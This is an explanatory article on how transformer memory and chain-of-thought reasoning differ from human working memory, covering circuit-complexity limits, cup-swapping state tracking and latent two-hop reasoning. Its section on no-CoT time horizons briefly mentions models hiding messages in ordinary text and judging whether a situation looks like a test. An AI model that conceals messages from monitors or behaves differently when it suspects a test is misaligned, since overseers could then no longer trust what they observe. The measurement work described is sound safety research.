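# How differences between language models and human cognition affect what reasoning models can do

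## What a model and a person keep from one step of thought to the next

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chat assistants and coding agents run on such models. Many of the strongest are reasoning models, which are trained to write a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. This training usually uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs.

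People and language models can often solve the same problem, but they carry different things from one step to the next. A person has a small, changeable working memory and a brain that changes with experience, while a model has a fixed set of learned numbers and a growing text. A task that depends on something the model does not keep may be difficult for it in a way that is hard to predict from its other abilities.

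### One question, followed through a model

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates text generation with the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, of which Meta's Llama-3-70B has 80. One run through the stack is called a forward pass. The layers' computations depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that store what the model has learned. Answering a question does not change the weights.

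The stack is a transformer, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. Many earlier networks for text were recurrent, meaning they took in one word at a time and passed an internal state from each word to the next. The transformer drops that state and relies on attention, which lets each token draw on the tokens before it. This makes training faster because a transformer can process a whole training text in parallel.

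Within a layer, attention is the only operation that moves information between tokens, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains; the rest of the layer works on each token separately. Attention gives every token a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The layer compares the current token's query $q_t$ with the key $k_j$ of every token so far, turns each match into a share $\alpha_{tj}$, and adds up the values $v_j$ in those proportions:

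$$o_t=\sum_{j=1}^{t}\alpha_{tj}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{tj}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key vector. The shares are positive and add up to one. At the end of the question, large shares might go to "Origin" and "Species" and a small one to "the".

After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Charles" should have a high probability. The software samples one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. If it sampled "Charles", "Darwin" should now have the highest probability. The text available to the model at each pass is its context, and the maximum length of that text is the context window.

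The next pass reuses keys and values computed in earlier passes. The sum above uses only the current token's query, but it uses the keys and values of every token so far. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that the software can therefore discard old queries and store old keys and values, in what is called the key-value cache. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates the cache's size for Llama-3-70B at 327,680 bytes per token. A context of 128,000 tokens needs 42 gigabytes of cache, compared with 140 gigabytes for the weights.

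So a model keeps both the words and a great deal of its computation from one token to the next, but under two restrictions.

The model cannot revise the keys and values it has cached for earlier tokens. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) contains a short proof that if two texts begin with the same *n* tokens, a transformer computes the same internal results for those tokens at every layer, whatever follows them. Singh describes the cache as "write-once per token and read-forever". The text and the weights therefore determine everything in the cache. If the cache is deleted and the model processes the same text again, it produces the same keys and values, apart from rounding differences.

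The other restriction is that attention carries results only upward through the layers, as Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) point out in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*. What layer 60 computes at one token is available to layer 61 and above at later tokens, but not to layer 5. It can reach the lower layers only through the sampled token, which enters at the bottom of the stack on the next pass. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits.

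Suppose the question were instead what year the person who wrote *The Origin of Species* was born. The model has to identify the author and then find his birth year. If the name emerges late in the stack, too few layers may remain to look up the year. A model that first writes "Charles Darwin" has the name available from the first layer of the next pass, so it can use every layer to find the year. This is one mechanical reason why a chain of thought helps. A model can also do some multi-step work inside the stack without writing it out, which researchers call latent reasoning, but the fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can do in sequence in a single pass.

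The standard transformer has this bottleneck, but language models with other designs may not. For example, Tirosh and colleagues propose a variant that also feeds a condensed form of the output probabilities back to the bottom layer.

### What outlasts the answer

A language model keeps the text and the cache from one token to the next. It does not directly carry forward the probabilities of the other candidate tokens. Once the software has sampled "Charles", the model continues from "Charles", even if another token was almost as likely.

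When the user replies, the harness (the software around the model) typically supplies the earlier conversation again with the new message at the end. The context usually opens with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see. Serving software can keep the cache for the unchanged part of the text, which Singh classes as lossless because it saves computation without changing the output. Some systems also permanently discard cached tokens that they predict will matter little. The harness also determines which text the model receives, and if it removes the chain of thought from an earlier turn, the model cannot consult that reasoning again.

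A language model starts each new conversation with only its weights and whatever text the harness supplies, which is why *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls language models natively stateless. An assistant can still greet a user by name a month later if its harness keeps notes. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of such a system into formation (extracting what looks useful from a conversation), evolution (merging it with older notes or resolving conflicts between them) and retrieval (fetching the notes that seem relevant to a new request). The model reads the retrieved notes as ordinary text and has no other memory of the conversation they came from.

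Only training changes a model's weights. Examples and corrections in the context can change its behaviour for as long as they stay there, which is called in-context learning, but Jurafsky and Martin stress that this leaves the weights unchanged. To store a lesson in the weights, a developer has to train the model further, which costs money and risks catastrophic forgetting, the severe loss of earlier abilities. Until then, the knowledge in the weights stops at the cutoff date of the training data.

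### What a person keeps

Psychologists distinguish working memory, which people use to hold and manipulate a small amount of information for seconds during a task, from long-term memory, the lasting store of facts, events and skills. *A Cognitive Neural Architecture Able to Learn and Communicate through Natural Language* summarises the best-known account of working memory, which Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed in 1974. In their model, a central executive directs two stores, a phonological loop for verbal material and a visuo-spatial sketchpad for images and locations. Baddeley later added an episodic buffer that combines the different kinds of material.

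Human working memory holds only a few items at once. George Miller suggested a limit of about seven items, such as unrelated digits. Nelson Cowan put it at about four chunks, where a chunk is a group that means something to the person. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but only four chunks for someone who recognises the groups. The same article reports that people can hold around eight digits, close to six concrete words, four or five colours, but only one or two shaded cubes. Work reviewed in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* found that the limit for verbal material falls to about three chunks when experimenters prevent people from silently rehearsing.

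Researchers still disagree about what limits working memory. According to many current theories, surveyed in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, working memory is the active part of long-term memory, and attention can keep only a few units active at once. Baddeley instead attributes the limit to working memory's separate stores. Either way, people cannot hold everything that reaches them, so they need selective attention, the ability to favour some sights, sounds or thoughts over others.

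People do much of this work in inner speech, which is talking to oneself silently. *The ConDialInt Model* lists working memory, mental arithmetic and complex problem solving among the activities that involve it. Inner speech resembles a model's chain of thought, but only loosely. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), in *Inner Speech*, find that inner speech varies considerably between individuals and over the life span, and Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, caution that language is a medium for expressing thought and should not be equated with it. A person can also imagine rotating a shape without using words.

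Long-term memory, like any learning system, overwrites old lessons if it changes quickly and misses things that happen only once if it changes slowly. According to the influential theory of complementary learning systems, the brain handles this by dividing the work between two regions. As *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* describes it, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, rapidly records each episode in a code that keeps it separate from similar ones. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, uses overlapping codes and slowly extracts what many episodes have in common.

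*A model of bi-directional interactions between complementary learning systems for memory consolidation* describes early evidence from patients with damage to the hippocampus, who have trouble forming new memories and retrieving recent ones. Researchers have also recorded the rat hippocampus replaying patterns of activity during sleep, and many of them think this replay gradually trains the neocortex. Learning a word shows why two systems would be useful. If a single trained network received further training on only the new word, the quick changes to its connections would damage its record of other words, according to *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words*. People, however, pick up at least some aspects of a new word quickly and keep their old vocabulary.

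The division between hippocampus and neocortex is not this clean. People can learn general patterns within minutes, faster than a slow-learning neocortex should allow, and the hippocampus seems to take part in that learning. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* adds that memory consolidation involves processes well beyond the exchange of signals between hippocampus and cortex.

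### The two side by side

| | Language model | Person | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Persistent memory** | The weights keep what training put there. A harness can keep notes between conversations. | Long-term memory takes in new facts and events throughout life, with gaps and errors. | A model can reread a note word for word, but only if the harness supplies it. |
| **Written reasoning** | A chain of thought returns intermediate results to the bottom of the stack. | Inner speech supports memory and arithmetic, and paper helps with longer problems. | People can change what they hold in mind without writing anything down. |
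| **Ignoring context** | Standard attention gives every earlier token a share above zero, though the share can be minute. | Selective attention restricts what occupies working memory, and distractions still get through. | Irrelevant text stays in a model's context until the harness removes it. |
| **Continual learning** | Context can change behaviour for a while. Only training changes the weights. | The hippocampus records quickly and the neocortex learns slowly. | Ordinary use of a model includes no step that consolidates the day's experience. |

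A model's weights and context window are unlikely to correspond one to one to a person's long-term memory and working memory, because the window is so much larger than working memory. According to *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), context windows have grown from a few thousand tokens to over a million, while a person can rarely hold more than four chunks. Rowe, in *Human cognition has the same limitations we criticise in LLMs*, nonetheless writes that a person's overload in a complex discussion "maps precisely to context window limitations". A model may not use all of a large window correctly, but it may still have the start of a conversation verbatim after a person has forgotten it. *United Minds or Isolated Agents* (2025) adds that a short problem with many interacting constraints can overload a model even when almost all of its window is free. On that view, working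 memory corresponds to how much the model can relate and manipulate at once, which the length of the window measures poorly.

The cache is also a poor match for working memory, because a person can replace an item in working memory but a model cannot edit its cache. Suppose a user writes that a meeting is at three and later that it has moved to four. The keys and values for "three" stay the same. The entries for the later message can reflect the change, since the model computed them with access to the earlier message, and a good model will attend more to them when someone asks for the time. But it has to favour the new entry over the old one every time the meeting time matters, whereas a person may stop thinking about three o'clock.

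### How to read a failure

Suppose the model still answers "three". The harness may have cut the second message to save space, in which case no model could have answered correctly and the software needs fixing. The test question may also have been ambiguous: if it was "When was the meeting?", the original time is a defensible answer. If both messages were in the context and the question was clear, the training is more likely at fault, and a model of the same design with different training might answer correctly. A single wrong answer cannot show that the architecture is at fault, which would require an argument that no setting of the weights could produce the right answer within the computation allowed, or at least failures that persist across many models and training methods.

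People would sometimes say "three" as well, so we can't tell whether the mistake reveals a difference between models and people without knowing how people do under the same conditions. Those conditions are easy to get wrong. A model with the full conversation in its context is more like a person with the transcript on the desk than a person working from memory.

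## Why following a sequence of swaps needs written steps

Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the second one. The cups in positions 2 and 4 swap places, then those in 1 and 4, 3 and 5, 1 and 3, and finally 2 and 5. Where is the ball? Researchers call this state tracking, because the solver has to keep a description of a situation (the state) correct as it changes. Following a chess game from its list of moves and working out what a program's variables contain have the same structure. *MET-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for AI models, includes a three-cup version that presents the swaps as either text or pictures.

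If we label the cups A to E, the ball is under B, and we can write down the arrangement after each swap:

| Swap | Arrangement afterwards | Position of the ball |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | A D C B E | 4 |
| 1 and 4 | B D C A E | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | B D E A C | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | E D B A C | 3 |
| 2 and 5 | E C B A D | 3 |

Each row depends only on the row above it and one swap, so the steps do not get harder as the list gets longer.

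### The same list in a single pass

If a model has to give the ball's final position in its next token, it has to do all the computation in one forward pass.

The obvious method handles one swap per layer. At the token for the first swap, layer 1 computes that the ball moves to position 4. At the token for the second swap, layer 2 reads that result and computes that the ball moves to position 1. Layer 5 puts the ball's position after five swaps in the cache, but only layer 6 and above can read it, so a sixth swap needs a sixth layer. This method therefore cannot finish a list with more swaps than the model has layers.

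A faster method combines swaps in pairs. Together, the first two swaps move the cup in position 1 to position 4, the cup in 2 to 1, and the cup in 4 to 2. This is true wherever the ball is, so the model can work it out before finding the ball's position. In the same round, it can combine the next two swaps, which move 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 1. In a second round, it combines these two results, which take the ball from 2 to 1 and then to 3. A third round adds the last swap, which leaves the ball where it is. The method therefore takes three rounds instead of five steps. Because each round halves the number of items left to combine, a list of 1,000 swaps needs about ten rounds.

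The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, though, while the number of layers is fixed. Some tasks have a shortcut that avoids this growth. With only two cups, every swap moves the ball to the other cup, so the solver only needs to know whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Attention can tally the whole list at once. Whether five cups have such a shortcut is a question for complexity theory.

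### TC0, NC1 and why the number of cups matters

Complexity theorists study such questions with Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that process zeros and ones. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate flips its input. The depth of a circuit is the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work simultaneously, so depth measures how many steps must happen one after another. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, and theorists ask how the circuits must grow as inputs get longer.

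TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input grows and their size grows only polynomially (for instance, with the square or cube of the input length). These circuits can use majority gates, and their gates can take any number of inputs. NC1 is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, so that doubling the input adds only a fixed number of levels. These circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs each. The pairing method shows that the five-cup problem is in NC1.

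Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 contains more, but nobody has proved it.

A transformer without written steps can solve only problems in TC0, assuming the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the usual kind of proof, which is to build a small constant-depth circuit for each operation in a layer and then join the circuits for all the layers. The number of layers is fixed, so the whole circuit also has constant depth. It needs majority gates, which TC0 allows, because attention computes averages.

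The other half of the argument is David Barrington's 1986 theorem that composing rearrangements of five objects is NC1-complete. This means that very simple circuits can translate any problem in NC1 into a list of such rearrangements. If constant-depth circuits could solve the five-cup problem, they could therefore solve every problem in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. So if the two classes differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer the five-cup question in one pass for lists of every length, whatever its weights.

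Barrington's theorem is about the whole arrangement, not just the ball. But five copies of a circuit that could track one ball, one copy for each starting position, would together give the whole arrangement without extra depth.

With four cups or fewer, the problem can be split into a fixed number of counting steps, like the odd-or-even count for two cups, so it stays in TC0. With five or more, it cannot be split this way. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) uses this to prove that tracking any fixed number of identical objects in a video is NC1-complete when there are at least five. The proof needs only swaps between neighbouring objects, so limiting the game to these simple swaps does not make it easier. The game does become easier if each object looks different, because the viewer can ignore the motion and find the right object in the last frame.

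### What writing adds

A model that writes out the arrangement after each swap does only a small, constant amount of work per step. To write the row for the fourth swap, it looks up the previous row and the fourth swap and combines them. The next pass takes in the new row, "E D B A C", as ordinary text at the first layer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. The number of steps the model can do in sequence therefore depends on how much it writes.

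Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, calculated what a given amount of writing buys. Let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve with $t(n)$ written tokens on an input of length $n$. Let $\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ be the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a step-by-step computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. Then

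$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))\;\subseteq\;\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))\;\subseteq\;\widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}\big(t(n)^2+n^2\big)$$

where the tilde means that logarithmic factors do not count. The left side holds because a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token per machine step. The right side limits how much more than that it can do.

| Tokens written for an input of length *n* | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
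|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to *n* | Every problem that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, and some others |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the class P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, so a number of written tokens proportional to the length of the list is enough.

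Li and colleagues explain why writing only log *n* tokens, as in the log *n* row, does not take the model out of TC0. If a model writes twenty tokens and each can be one of two symbols, there are about a million possible chains. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. When the chain has only log *n* tokens, the number of possible chains grows polynomially with *n*, which TC0 allows. A longer chain has too many possibilities to check this way.

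Li and colleagues also show that a transformer that writes *T* tokens can simulate any circuit with *T* gates by writing the value of one gate at a time. Their construction can use a different transformer for each input length, so it allows more than a test of a single model would. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions need an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered normalisation step. These positive results therefore apply to close variants of the transformers in use. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

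### Small transformers with and without written steps

Li and colleagues checked whether the predicted difference appears in trained models. They trained small transformers from scratch on four tasks, varying the number of layers and keeping the width at 512. They trained separately for each input length, and each run lasted up to a million training steps with 64 new examples per step.

One of the four tasks, adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 2 or 7, is in TC0. The other three probably require serial work: composing permutations of five objects, repeatedly squaring a number modulo a prime, and evaluating a logic circuit gate by gate.

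The researchers compared three kinds of training. In the base setting, the model learned to give the answer directly. In the chain-of-thought setting, it learned to write the partial results and read them back. Since training on partial results also gives the model more information, they added a "hint" setting, in which the model learned to predict the same partial results but never got them back as input.

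On the permutation task, models without a chain of thought mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing one of five numbers. Only the models that wrote their steps solved it well. On repeated squaring, one layer was enough with written steps, but models without them had great difficulty. Across the three serial tasks, models without written steps needed many layers or failed altogether, while models with them succeeded once they had more than a few layers. For addition, by contrast, one layer was enough for remainders modulo 2, and shallow models in the hint setting did well with remainders modulo 7 until the inputs became long.

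A chain counted as correct only if the model predicted every token in it correctly, so the scoring did not favour writing out steps. The hint setting gave the models the partial results as training targets, yet shallow models still failed on the serial tasks. This suggests that the benefit of writing steps comes largely from feeding the results back in as input. Because each model was trained and tested on the same input length, these experiments cannot show whether a model that learned on ten swaps could follow a thousand.

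### How much the theorem can explain

The argument about the five cups depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has ruled out that TC0 equals P, which would make the supposed barrier disappear for a large range of problems. A weaker barrier does not depend on the conjecture. Li and colleagues prove that if a transformer's numbers have a fixed number of bits, as they do on real hardware, one pass can solve only problems in AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates. AC0 circuits provably cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones, let alone follow five cups.

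However, all these results concern what happens as the input grows without limit. The small transformers of Li and colleagues used 16-bit numbers and still learned to add modulo 2, although the AC0 theorem implies that such a model must fail on long enough sequences. The researchers' explanation is that theirs were too short.

For any fixed length of list, a deep enough transformer can in principle use the pairing method. If each round took two layers, an 80-layer model such as Llama-3-70B would have room for 40 rounds, enough for about a trillion swaps, far more than would fit in its context window. So if a large model loses track of the ball after twenty swaps, the TC0 limit is not the reason. More likely, training did not produce weights that carry out the pairing method. The number of steps a large model can do without writing therefore has to be measured.

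### Learning to follow longer lists

The theorems about chains of thought also show only that suitable weights exist. A model that has learned to update the arrangement for five swaps may not handle five hundred, even though the step is always the same, because it has to find the right swap among hundreds of similar ones and the latest arrangement among hundreds of old ones. This gets harder as the text grows.

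Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, studied almost exactly the ball-and-cups problem. Their one-layer model had to write the ball's position after each rearrangement in a series. They proved that ordinary gradient-based training can find weights that solve this task, then tested the trained models on longer series. After training on series of five steps, a model that only had to follow rotations of six positions was almost perfect at 160 steps. A model that had to follow arbitrary rearrangements of five objects succeeded only up to a small multiple of its training length.

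The difference comes from how narrowly the model learns to focus its attention. Only one rotation moves the ball from a given position to another, but 24 of the 120 rearrangements of five cups do. With rearrangements, irrelevant entries in the list are therefore more often consistent with the right answer, so training concentrates the model's attention less on the relevant ones. In a longer list, that attention spreads over more irrelevant entries. Huang and colleagues partly overcame this by training the model on its own written solutions to ten-step lists, then repeating the process at 20 and 40 steps. The final model did nearly as well as the rotation model on lists of up to 160 steps.

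Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) reach a more pessimistic result in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. They study transformers with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, and require a guarantee that what the models learn from short chains of thought will carry over to much longer ones. Under this stricter requirement, the models can learn only problems in TC0, which is no more than transformers can solve without writing any steps, so a chain of thought gives them no advantage.

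Kraus and colleagues address this by changing what the model writes. Each item gets its own label, which they call a signpost, so that the model can find it without counting positions. The model also records changes instead of values, for example "position 1 went from B to E" instead of "position 1 holds E". It can then work out what position 1 holds by counting the changes to and from each value, without identifying the latest entry. They prove that a transformer using both methods and an unlimited supply of labels can learn to imitate any Turing machine at any length. In their experiments, transformers trained from scratch with ordinary formats failed to generalize to longer permutation problems, and the new formats helped. Putting the same ideas into the prompt also improved the results of existing models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

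The two papers are easier to reconcile than they seem. Huang and colleagues give every step its own variable name, and the number of names limits how long a problem can be, so the names work much like signposts. Numbering the swaps in a long list and asking the model to repeat the numbers should therefore help it follow them.

Another option is to train on a mixture of lengths, but this takes more data. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), transformers learned state tracking fairly efficiently when all the sequences had the same length, but needed much more data to learn several lengths at once.

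Writing may also not be the best way to carry a result back to the lower layers. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a language model that passes an internal state forward as it reads. Trained on short sequences and tested on up to 100 updates, it handled the longer sequences better than a model with a written chain of thought. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) found that running the same layers repeatedly also helped, and by much more than enlarging a fixed-depth transformer. Accuracy still fell towards chance on much longer sequences. These results fit the explanation that what matters is having a path back to the lower layers, whether or not it uses text. They also suggest that such a path is not enough on its own to handle sequences of any length.

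### One long chain or many short ones

Running a model many times and taking a vote can't replace letting it write more in the five-cup task if each run has to answer immediately. Runs that guess at random will spread their votes over the five positions, and checking a guess requires following the swaps.

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, prove a general version of this for a task about graphs, which are networks of points and connecting lines. The model has to decide which of two points is connected to a starting point. One chain of polynomial length can solve the task. Under an assumption similar to the one about NC1, a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than a coin toss on large graphs. This is because many short chains amount to many shallow circuits side by side, and a vote adds only a little depth, so the whole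 procedure stays in TC0.

They then trained four-layer transformers on graphs with a series of forks, where some branches were dead ends. Models that learned to write out a full search, including the wrong turns, solved the hardest version perfectly. Models trained to write only the path the search found produced a valid chain 11.16% of the time, and models trained on the shortest path never did. All the models had the same number of training tokens. The shortest-path models could not compute far enough ahead to determine which branch to take. By the researchers' formula, a random walker has a 1 in 768 chance of tracing the shortest path in the hardest version, so matching one long search would take hundreds of short attempts.

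Three open reasoning models with 32 billion weights showed the same pattern. They needed about a thousand tokens to do better than guessing, and below that extra votes hardly helped. Beyond a certain length, additional parallel runs were a better use of compute than longer chains. Mirtaheri and colleagues limit their conclusion to the graph task, and a different mix may work better on other problems.

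### How people do it

A person watching the cups move does not have to write anything down. They keep their eyes on the right cup, and its new position replaces the old one in working memory. Their attention may wander, but they have no equivalent of a model's fixed number of layers to limit how many swaps they can follow.

Keeping track of several objects is much harder. In *Age and Species Comparisons of Visual Mental Manipulation Ability*, researchers tested adults, children aged six to eight and a grey parrot called Griffin. They hid two to four coloured pompoms under cups, swapped pairs of cups up to four times, then named a colour and asked where it was. Participants therefore had to keep track of every pompom. According to the review *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, Griffin matched the humans with two pompoms. With three, he beat the children, and he also beat the adults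 as the number of swaps rose, which suggests that the adults were already making mistakes. His performance fell with four cups and more than two swaps.

Models have done badly on video versions of the game. Liu and Lee showed a range of models twelve-second clips with three identical objects and five swaps, and all scored close to the one in three expected from guessing. These results do not confirm the argument about TC0, which concerns five or more objects and very long sequences. Most models failed after a single swap, and the stronger reasoning models misperceived the motion and wrote out logical sequences of swaps that had not happened in the video. When Liu and Lee trained a model called Molmo2 to write down the objects' paths before answering, its accuracy rose above 90%.

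A comparison between people and models also has to account for timing. A person watching the swaps sees them one at a time and has a second or two for each, while a model that answers in one pass gets the whole list and has to respond at once. A person would also be guessing if they had to answer immediately after glancing at a list of fifty swaps.

With enough time, a person could work through the fifty swaps by keeping a finger on the list and remembering only where the ball is. To track all five cups, they would probably want paper so they don't forget the last arrangement, since five separate items are more than working memory usually holds. A model that writes its steps still has every earlier arrangement in its context, but it may look up the wrong one.

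## How much reasoning a model does without writing

The circuit argument about the five cups shows that a model with a fixed number of layers must fail once the list is long enough, but it doesn't show how much a real model can work out before it has to write something down. In 2026, researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and several partner groups tried to measure this. They made models answer immediately and rated each question's difficulty by how long a person needs to solve it.

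### Tasks measured in human minutes

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks. The questions covered mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use, and safety-related skills such as hiding a message in ordinary text. For each benchmark, the researchers wrote prompts and restricted the output format so the model could not write reasoning before its answer.

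They also needed to know how long each question takes a human, which they defined as the average time for a person with a calculator, paper and a pencil but no language model. Some benchmarks already had this data, and the researchers ran small trials for others. For the rest, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 examples of human times and asked it to estimate.

They then fitted a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the human time $t$:

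$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\log t)}}$$

With the fitted values of $a$ and $b$, the curve crosses one half at $t=e^{a/b}$, which is the model's 50% time horizon. For GPT-5.5, the horizon is about three minutes. Since 2019, it has doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691 days, which corresponds to growth by a factor of 1.4 to 4.5 per year. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a doubling time of 182 days for models that are allowed to write and use tools. Ward and colleagues report that the two trends separate after GPT-4 because most of the later gains came from written reasoning.

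The human times are the weakest part of the estimate. If they were all double the correct values, the true horizon would be 90 seconds, but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that depend on a question's difficulty would distort the doubling time too, for example if Opus 4.7 overestimated how long people need for hard questions. The researchers included noise in the human times when they calculated the interval, and they found roughly the same doubling time using only questions with measured times, which supports the trend more than it supports the three-minute horizon.

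The researchers also tried a measure that doesn't depend on how long humans take. They had a small reasoning model, o3-mini, attempt each question eight times, and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. By this measure, GPT-5.5 can answer questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, without writing any reasoning of its own. This figure doubles every 437 days (341 to 571). This interval is narrower partly because the researchers did not model uncertainty in the token counts.

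Even if the human times were exact, three minutes of human work would not mean three minutes' worth of reasoning inside the model. Some of the questions test recall, and a model may have memorised something that a person has to work out. The people could also take notes on paper, while the model had to answer without writing anything down first. However, reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately in training, so a better prompt might improve their results, and Ward and colleagues therefore regard their figure as a lower bound. They think three minutes could be enough to decide whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not to make a complicated long-term plan.

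### A question with two hops

An average over 43 benchmarks is little help in understanding what happens inside the model, so researchers who study this often use two-hop questions, which require finding one fact and using it to look up another. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" The first hop leads to John Lennon and the second to Yoko Ono.

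If the model has to answer immediately, it must make both hops in order within one forward pass, as with Darwin's birth year. If the weights that link Lennon to Ono are in an earlier layer than those that link "Imagine" to Lennon, the model identifies Lennon too late to look up Ono.

There is direct evidence that models can reason in steps without writing them down. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes an experiment in which Biran and colleagues located the first hop of a two-hop question in a model's early layers and the second in later ones. When they copied the result from a late layer back into an earlier one, the model corrected up to 66% of the answers it had got wrong.

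However, a correct answer does not prove that the model made two hops. Many texts mention *Imagine* and Yoko Ono together, so a model could learn the association without going through Lennon. Balesni and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing 693 sets of facts of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on these facts. For 450 sets, the training data also contained the two-hop question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn how to combine such facts. They then tested the models on the two-hop questions for the other 243 sets.

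The models recalled the individual facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write their steps. Without writing, they did no better than chance.

For newly learned facts, the order of the layers can't be the only obstacle. If it were, the model should have succeeded on about half the pairs, because their facts would have ended up in the right order by luck. Llama 3 8B also failed when the right order was forced by training the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into higher ones.

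But the same models could answer without writing when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one they had learned naturally. After training on "Kevin's favorite programming language is Python", a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language. Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can do two-hop reasoning internally, and that experiments with artificial facts may make them look worse at it than they are.

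It is unclear how large a model must be to do this kind of reasoning without writing. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of ordinary text. Each prompt gave three people's birth years, said which other people were born in the same years, and asked for the birth year of one of those others. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. The best transformers were right about 50% of the time, but adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

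Larger models reason better without writing. Brauer and colleagues asked models for the last letter of a name that the question described but didn't state, such as "the capital of the Indian state of Haryana". DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights, answered 61% correctly without writing, and Kimi K2, which has a trillion, answered 69%. They also cite Ryan Greenblatt's finding that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 18% of three-hop questions correctly. The question sets were different, so the gap between 61% and 18% isn't a reliable measure of how much a third hop lowers accuracy.

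### Dots, counting and repeated problems

Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 18% to 34% when the prompt contained 300 counting tokens ("1 2 3 4 5" and so on) unrelated to the question. Researchers call such text filler. Greenblatt also tried filler and repeated copies of the problem on competition mathematics. With these additions, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 45% to 51%, still without writing any reasoning.

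Filler tokens, such as dots after the question, can help because the model does a separate computation for every token in every layer. Each dot therefore gives the model another place to compute and store intermediate results. There, the model can attend to the question and use the dot's vectors to work out part of the answer. Attention then makes the results available at the token where the answer begins.

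The dots do not give the model more steps in sequence, because each new pass takes in another dot rather than a written result. With 60 layers, 300 dots still allow at most 60 layers of sequential computation. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) point out in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a transformer with filler therefore remains in TC0, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, even if the amount of filler grows polynomially with the length of the input. The model could not solve the five-cup problem for lists of every length, however many dots it had.

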